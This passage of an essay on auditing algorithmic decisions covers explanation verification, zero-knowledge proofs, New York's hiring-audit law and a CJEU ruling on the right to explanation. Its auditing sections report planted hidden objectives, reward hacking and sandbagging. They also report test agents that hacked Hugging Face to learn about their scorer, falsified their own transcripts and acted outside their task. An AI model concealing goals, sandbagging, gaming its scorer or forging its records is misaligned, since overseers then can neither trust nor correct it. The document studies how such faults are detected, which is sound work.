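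An opinion can also be mistaken for an outcome. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a woman whose radiologist asked for more images because of a spot on her mammogram that the tool had not marked. A week later, a second radiologist looked at the new images and judged the spot benign. This agreed with the tool, but it was only another radiologist's opinion, and the researchers note that nobody can be sure without following the patient's health for longer.

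The same caution applies to the two police officers who preferred new hotspots to familiar ones for a reason unrelated to where burglaries were likely. Their choice was a mistake if the familiar squares had more burglaries and nobody was watching them. But patrol officers may have been watching those squares without being prompted, in which case it was more useful to put the new ones on a slide.

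Field studies do show that the accuracy of a model is not a reliable measure of the accuracy of the advice people receive. Someone could measure exactly how often the Dutch heat maps were right and still know little about how accurate the slides were.

### Who takes the blame

Institutions often put a person between a model and a decision so that someone is answerable for the result, and in some cases the law requires human review. That person can fairly answer only for what she could have known or changed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who protects an automated system by taking the blame for it, even though she had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

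A rapid response nurse at Duke would fit the role well. The hospital required her to report every alert, forbade her to diagnose and gave her no explanation of the alerts to pass on. The studies don't describe anyone blaming a nurse for a wrong alert, but nurses faced irritation and suspicion from physicians. Scientific American describes a similar, more recent experience among nurses, who had to deal with the problems caused by an imperfect product that had become policy.

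People can also blame an algorithm for a human's decision. If the police had harassed the man on the slide, he and the patrol officers might well have complained about the algorithm, and the person who had actually picked him would have gone unnoticed.

One of the lung radiologists told the researchers, "At the end of the day, you're still responsible." That seems reasonable in her department, because she could examine each mark and overrule it. It is less reasonable for a bone-age radiologist, who was given only an unexplained number to accept or reject, although she could still rely on her own reading of the X-ray. An intelligence analyst can answer for a classifier's limits only if she gets its error rates and has the training to understand them. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for models, which would make the people who approve a system partly responsible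 for the result.

Sendak and colleagues also consider the people who design and manage the system, as well as the individual clinician. Their team kept monitoring and maintaining Sepsis Watch after the launch, under the motto "You build it, you own it," and kept a large screen in the office that showed what the model was doing.

To assign blame fairly, an investigator has to compare the model's original output with the message that reached the decision-maker. At Duke, a database stored the risk scores, and nurses wrote a note in the record of each patient who needed treatment. An investigator can learn much less from a police slide that mixes predictions with hand-picked suspects without labeling either.

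## Proofs about checking explanations from outside

An investigator who has a model's output and the accompanying explanation still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. A lender that refuses a loan usually also runs the software that explains the refusal, and it would rather give a reason nobody can contest than one an applicant could take to court. Several studies have shown that providers can manipulate explanations. Anyone could check the lender's explanations if it published its model, but companies that see their models as valuable property would resist publishing them.

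Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders can check explanations without access to the model, by pooling the decisions and explanations that many people have received. Say a lender tells an applicant that it refuses everyone who earns under £20,000 and has lived at their address for less than two years. If an auditor finds another applicant who fits that description and got a loan, the explanation is at least partly wrong. The auditor needs only a collection of cases, decisions and explanations, but it may have to be very large.

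### What the auditor measures

In this framework, a model *f* gives each case *x* one of two decisions. An explanation consists of a region *Rₓ* around the case and a simple rule *gₓ*, which the provider claims will match the model inside the region. Anchors fit this description directly. LIME and gradient methods fit it more loosely, because they give a linear rule but usually don't state the size of the region.

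The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region on which the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

Here *x′* is a random case from the population. The explainability loss is the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor picks. With γ = 0.2, an explainability loss of 0.1 means one person in ten received an explanation that is wrong about at least a fifth of the people it covers. Averaging the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

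Locality, written λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that the provider uses. It doesn't measure quality. The local loss is zero if a region contains only the applicant, because the rule just has to repeat her decision, but a rule for a region that contains everyone has to be as complicated as the model.

### How many cases the auditor needs

The auditor can check an explanation only against other cases in its region, so small regions are a problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method and nearly any population, some model with anchor-style explanations will defeat the method. The auditor gets the explainability loss wrong at least a third of the time if she sees no more than this many cases:

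$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

She tolerates some error in both the threshold γ and her final answer, and ε is the larger of these two tolerances. The other symbols, *c*₀ and *c*₁, are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as many cases.

They also give a method that works if the auditor has enough data. She splits her cases in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, she needs at most

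$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where ε₁ is the error she tolerates in the threshold and ε₂ the error in her answer.

These numbers grow quickly. Suppose a model has *d* inputs, all independent and uniform, and each explanation covers the half of every input's range that the applicant falls in. Each explanation's region then holds a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all cases. The last column of the table uses the second formula with γ = 0.2 and both tolerances at 0.1, so it is only a rough guide.

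| Inputs | Share of cases in one region | Pairs in the same region among 10,000 applicants | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | about 6 million | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | about 48 | 2.6 billion |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | almost certainly none | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

With 50 inputs, even if all eight billion people on Earth applied for a loan, an applicant would have about a 1 in 140,000 chance of sharing her region with anyone else.

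The 48 pairs in the second row reveal little because they give only one comparison per region. Suppose one lender's explanations are each wrong about 10% of the people they cover, so all of them pass at γ = 0.2. Another lender's explanations are perfect 90% of the time, but the remaining 10% are wrong about everyone else in the region and fail. An auditor with one other case per region finds a conflict 10% of the time with either lender. Two other cases per region would distinguish the lenders, since both cases would conflict with the explanation 1% of the time for the first lender and 10% of the time for the second. The proof of the lower bound uses models for which even several cases per region give no information, and the number of cases required rises as the auditor demands more precision.

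*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports this negative result for anchors. If the model could be any function, the number of cases the auditor needs grows in proportion, up to logarithmic factors, to the size of the largest set of cases in which no case lies in another's region. In the example, that set has 2ᵈ members, one per region.

Some real explanations are easier to audit than the example implies. If a rule has three conditions and each covers half of an input's range, the rule covers an eighth of the cases, however many other inputs the model has. Real inputs are also correlated, which tends to put more people in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors on tables with few columns can be auditable. They are much less hopeful about images, where a heat map fits one picture so closely that its implied rule would hardly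 work for any other.

Regions can be tiny even if the provider is not hiding anything. In another of their examples, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. They prove that any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population, where d is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The provider could choose a larger region, but no straight boundary would fit the curve inside it.

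These proofs don't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or rule a set of Shapley values describes. The lower bound is also a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much auditors will find in practice. But an auditor who doesn't trust the provider can't assume that its model is easier to audit than the worst case.

Passing an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. The lender's rule about low earners with short residences might be true of everyone it covers, and every explanation using it would then pass, even if the model also refuses better-paid applicants because of their ethnicity.

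### Audits that rely on honest explanations

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of cases an auditor must submit, if the provider tells the truth. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who wants to know whether changing one feature alone, such as sex, ever changes a model's decision. She submits cases she chooses, and the provider returns a decision and an explanation for each. Without explanations, she would try random pairs of cases that differ only in sex. If 5% of such pairs get different decisions, she needs 59 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

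If an auditor knows that the model is linear, one counterfactual is enough to show whether it uses sex. Suppose the score is twice the applicant's income plus her years of residence, in suitable units, and the lender requires a score of 10. An applicant with an income of 2 and a residence of 1 scores 5. The nearest case that qualifies has an income of 4 and a residence of 2. The changes, 2 and 1, are in the same proportion as the weights, because the shortest path to a linear model's threshold changes each input in proportion to its weight. The counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, so sex has a weight of zero.

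This shortcut works only with ordinary straight-line distance. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance that favours changing few features, which might leave sex unchanged even if the model used it. The shortcut also fails for a deep network, because the network's response to a feature can differ from case to case.

*XAudit* finds that other explanations reduce the number of queries by less. For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the decision. On data about credit defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that a tree with 1,030 nodes used sex as a feature, compared with 905 for random testing. She may have to explore the whole tree to establish that it does not use sex. Anchors do not reduce the number of queries in the worst case, though typical ones more than halved the number needed to learn a linear model of income.

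Honesty makes such a difference because a true counterfactual saves the auditor a search. The lender claims that the altered case would get the loan and that no closer case would. She can check the first claim with one query. To check the second, she has to rule out every closer case, which is computationally hard for some kinds of model. If she samples closer cases at random instead, she may miss one that would get the loan.

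Anchors are easier to check if the auditor can generate realistic cases that satisfy the rule, because the bound for random cases then doesn't apply. With 738 such cases, she has at least a 95% chance of estimating an anchor's precision to within five percentage points, however small its region is. But testing the feature directly took only 59 pairs, so Yadav and colleagues recommend that an auditor who suspects the provider of lying ignore the anchors and test random pairs. No number of queries can prove that the answers come from the model that makes the real decisions.

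### Giving the auditor more access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or even its training data. With white-box access, she could run the model on as many cases in a region as she liked.

An auditor who has the model's weights would still need data about the population to know which cases are common. Suppose a lender's rule is wrong only about self-employed applicants. The rule's local loss depends on how many self-employed people apply, which she can't learn from the weights. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating the average decision in each region can be impossible even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the population is unknown.

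*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which a model's owner performs most of the evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer. A local loss is such a claim if both sides agree on how to generate the cases, so the owner could do most of the computing for it.

With trusted hardware, a provider can have a model audited without handing over the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that certain processors keep a program's memory encrypted and sign a report identifying the code they loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the provider and the auditor load the model, the tests and the test data into such a processor, which publishes signed results and keeps the weights confidential. This method is fast, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

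A provider could also attest that its explanations are stable, which by Günther and colleagues' results can make an otherwise uninformative gradient informative. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certificates that explanations are stable. It isn't feasible to compute exactly how fast a large network's explanations change, so for deep networks the method averages explanations over many noisy copies of the case. If two applicants' cases are similar, their noisy copies are too, so their averaged explanations can't differ by much. However, averaging may blur the jump in the model's behaviour that an applicant would want to contest. The applicant also needs some reason to believe the certificate.

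### Proving that an explanation comes from a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs for LIME explanations.

The lender first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. This short string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't find different weights that match it. When an applicant submits her details, she gets a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof covers every step of LIME, including the committed model's score for each altered copy of her case. LIME alters the copies at random. So that neither side can choose the copies alone, the lender commits to a secret number in advance, the applicant sends another, and the two numbers together determine the copies.

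Finding the best weighted sum inside the proof would be slow, so the lender finds a weighted sum outside the proof and proves only that its error is close to the lowest possible. To do this, the lender supplies a lower bound on the error of any weighted sum. If the bound is 0.98 and the explanation's error is 0.99, a better sum could reduce the error by at most 0.01.

The applicant can check all this without anyone else's data, so it no longer matters how few people share her region. *ExpProof* also includes BorderLIME, a variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when everyone close to the applicant gets the same decision, because ordinary LIME then has little to explain.

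*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) does something similar for images. Its network compares satellite photographs to determine whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heat map with a proof that the map came from the committed network.

| Explanation | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
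|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Network with two layers of 16 units | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds |
| BorderLIME | Same | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds |
| Heat map | Image network with 463 parameters | 2.3 hours of processor time | 0.5 seconds |

The heat map took about four seconds to compute, but proving it required a 35-gigabyte key. Esposito and colleagues calculate that the proof would be worthwhile only if about 2,250 jurors would otherwise have to compute the map themselves.

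These are tiny networks, but provers for large models have improved quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens. *ExpProof* scores 300 altered copies per explanation, and proving that many passes at zkLLM's speed would take 2.8 days. *Sable* (2026) reports a much faster rate for another zero-knowledge prover, FlashProve. If that rate carried over to the same task, the 300 proofs would take about an hour and a quarter. This estimate is rough because FlashProve ran on newer hardware with a different kind of model and shorter texts.

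Even an hour per explanation is too slow for routine letters, though it might be acceptable for a disputed mortgage. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs. It attributed this to the cost of producing such proofs for the largest models.

### What such a proof leaves unproved

A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but the explanation may still be uninformative, and LIME's weighted sum may fit the model badly near the applicant. *ExpProof* measures this fit in separate experiments by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's at 1,000 nearby points. The applicant's proof doesn't include a measure of fit.

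Training may also have produced a model whose decisions are biased but whose explanations look harmless, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling this out requires a proof of how the lender trained the model.

Proofs of training exist but are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes about two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, and the proof would not cover the original training.

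*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a kind of proof that requires less computation. For a 13-billion-parameter model, committing to the weights takes about half an hour, and proving the main calculations for a 512-token test takes 131 seconds. But the proof certifies only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. A model could reach that score and still have learned to discriminate in ways the test didn't cover.

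The proof also assumes that the applicant's details are correct. In *ExpProof* she supplies them, but a real lender may add records she has never seen. If one of those records gives the wrong income, the lender can still produce a valid proof.

Finally, the proof ends at the model's output. A loan officer may overrule the model, or shorten the explanation before sending it on.

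## Trials and reports of audits

To measure how much auditors find, researchers need to know what faults a model contains. They therefore plant a fault in the model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### A planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

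One technique from the trial is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

Three successes in four attempts is a good result, but it concerns one model with one objective, and the same people can't repeat the search now that they know the answer. AI agents can repeat it because each run starts with no memory of the others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of runs when it could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to look inside the network. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers pooled the findings of many runs, which raised the success rate to 42%.

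Running more agents only partly solves the problem. If each run has a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 75% chance of at least one success, but the auditor still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agents' successes, and someone who can only send questions to a model has neither. The success rates may also be inflated, since the researchers used the same trial to develop the agent.

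### A benchmark of faulty models

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on a single target, so they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

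The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
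| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. This tool, like the two below it in the table, helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts. Without those prompts, success stayed at about 35%, partly because agents didn't use the tools they had. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

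White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, made little difference on some others, and lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, did the most harm. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

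One planted behaviour resembles a fault that might worry an auditor of grades or job applications. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would see nothing wrong. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

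Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model not to confess it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring fault would resemble. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also succeed more often with the same tools.

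### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every model in that benchmark had something wrong with it, and the benchmark did not penalize the agent for wrong guesses. Real auditors also have to clear sound models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both skills at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example to seem less dangerous.

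One team prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming and which were honest.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and train simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect deception, but they could not train the models themselves. They classified one of the five models correctly and flagged all three honest ones as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

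When training was allowed, a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full ability of the sandbagging models, including one that the auditors had missed. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use it to remove any sandbagging without knowing whether it was present.

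Taylor and colleagues warn that a trial with one team of auditors and so few models can't provide reliable error rates. The team that prepared the models was also trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest company might. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find.

### How much access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors with only this access have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows their tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

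An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can retrain the model a little to see whether a missing ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and uses the system, including training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. If an auditor learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, for example, she knows which biases to test for.

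They give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only produce examples of answers that do or don't seem tailored. With white-box access, an auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than those examples that the model doesn't tailor its answers. This seems right, although another classifier might succeed where the first failed. A successful classifier would be less conclusive, because a model can represent a user's politics without tailoring its answers to them.

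Companies object that such access could expose trade secrets, and leaked weights could also help people misuse a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. The paper defends black-box access as the minimum that auditors should have, partly because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about a trained network without the weights, but that isn't a reason to deny auditors the weights.

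Casper and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks. A company could let auditors run white-box tests remotely through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. It would have to design the interface carefully, because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the model. It could also have auditors work on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues add that competitors regularly try to hire a company's employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

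The trials support giving auditors more access, but not white-box tools in particular. The most useful permissions were to search the training data, to train the model, and to prompt it outside the usual chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues class the last as black-box access, but a company that offers only a chat window doesn't provide it. An auditor who reports "black-box access" should therefore list what that access allowed her to do.

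Information from the company can also help an auditor interpret her results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the evaluators more confident that their measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An auditor who can't check any of these answers has to rely on the company's honesty.

### Bias audits in New York City

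In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must check each tool every year for race and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of that group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of possible discrimination. For example, if a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 88 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 44%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.88.

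A rejected woman can't learn from this ratio why the tool rejected her. The ratio would be the same if the tool had advanced 88 different women, even the 88 least qualified. It also doesn't show which features the tool relies on, so a tool that penalised gaps in employment could pass even if those gaps had nothing to do with the job. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' work as auditors, describes purely mathematical tests as insufficient to prevent discrimination.

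Few employers published even this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, both under 5%. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software, and those that decide it doesn't have nothing to publish. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

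The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools would pass, or perhaps employers with bad results concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. According to AI Audits USA, the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

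In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the comptroller's office says the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose least. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

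### An audit from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both research organisations, to investigate. Like someone auditing last year's loan refusals, they were examining past events, and they couldn't submit new inputs to the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

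For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers.

The investigators' findings changed as their access widened. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete this set was, they randomly sampled messages from the agents' message board and searched the set for transcripts of the agents that had written them. For 15 messages about the attack, they found transcripts from only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the test more thoroughly and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

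OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in this set. They discovered only during this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a false result for a command. They found this in at least 96 transcripts. The cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

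Auditors of ordinary assessments could also use this check for completeness. An auditor could collect 100 refusal letters from applicants and see whether the lender's log contains the decision behind each one. If it contains only 30 of them, the log is a poor basis for conclusions about the lender's other decisions.

### Inferring motives from text

To find out why the agents had joined the attack, the investigators relied mostly on the agents' chains of thought. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their reasons, allowing several for each agent. It classified 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the automatic scorer that would grade their work, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts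 for about 30%.

Wijk and colleagues cautiously conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. They didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted another agent's transcript for the solution in it or for clues about the scoring.

Chains of thought can leave out what influenced a model, so an admission is better evidence than the absence of one. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. They also discussed cheating openly and didn't seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, which makes these passages more believable. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but the agents may not have written it down, or the scans may have missed it. The investigators say they can't rule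 out stronger cases.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on. It wrote more than a thousand pages, once overlooked a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent's misleading description of malicious code was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

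OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

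OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the account also covers what happened before and after the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not see the account before publication or check its claims.

### Records that make a later audit possible

If a loan applicant disputes a refusal a year later, an auditor can check the decision only if the lender kept the right records at the time, starting with whether it used a model. In New York, the lack of that information was enough to make enforcement fail.

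The lender needs the model's exact weights, the code that prepared the inputs and the approval threshold. If it rents a model from another company, the provider may change or withdraw that version, so the contract should set how long the provider will keep it. Without the original model, an auditor can read what happened but can't test what would have happened if the applicant had been younger. OpenAI had a security reason to restrict access to its model, but a company could keep a sealed copy and let auditors query it under supervision.

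The lender should store the inputs as the model received them. If it later corrects the applicant's income in its database, a rerun with the new figure could produce an approval and hide the original error. For a language model, the stored input should include the whole prompt, with any instructions and attached documents, because a hint anywhere in it can change the result.

Each log entry needs the output, the model version and the time. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as clock readings the agents saw. In a test with plenty of clues, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of minutes could matter in a loan case if the question is whether the loan officer formed her own view before she saw the score. Neither the model nor the staff under investigation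 should be able to edit the log. At OpenAI, some agents altered the record of their own actions while it was being made.

The lender should save the model's output, the decision and the letter sent to the applicant as separate records, and record who made any changes between them and why. Suppose the model scored an applicant at 0.6, above the approval threshold of 0.5, but the loan officer refused the application. If the file contains only the refusal, an auditor may look for a fault in the model when the officer had a separate reason for refusing. The officer's note is just as important when the officer agrees with the model, because it may show whether the officer checked the applicant's documents or only copied the score.

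## Court rulings and statutes on the duty to explain

Good records don't help an applicant if the lender can refuse to show them. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this is a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding introduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025 in a dispute over a phone contract.

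### A contract for ten euros a month

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK about the logic behind the assessment. The agency had sent her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It challenged the order in court, arguing that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the score had come about.

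For example, suppose the agency gives CK 80 points for her age, 70 for her sex and 15 for her address. The average is 55, and the operator requires 60. If she knows only that the three factors count equally, she can't tell which one led the operator to refuse her a contract. If the agency tells her that 30 points for her address would have been enough, she can at least check whether it has the right address.

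The agency told her nothing more after the ruling, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The court also noticed that the agency's information seemed false, because the score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy even for €10 a month.

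The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her. The judges answered that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Its main purpose is to help people dispute a fully automated decision, as the GDPR allows. The judges reasoned that people can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

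The agency would not satisfy this right by handing over the algorithm or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This would be easy to understand, but the agency could still choose a counterfactual that gives CK no grounds for complaint.

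The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough. The agency also has to explain why the result it sent CK differs from the one that led to the refusal. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the CJEU's answer does not guarantee this. She can check her own data under another part of the same article. The expert had also wanted the agency to list the scores it produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test its account against them. Even that list might not have been enough, because a model with many inputs may have scored few people who resemble her.

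Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person assessed may see. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. So even if CK never sees the formula, the authority or a court can, though it may need help to understand it, as the Vienna court did.

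American courts have been more accommodating. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, writes that they accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, the re-arrest score that Rudin criticises, when a separate rationale supported the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision
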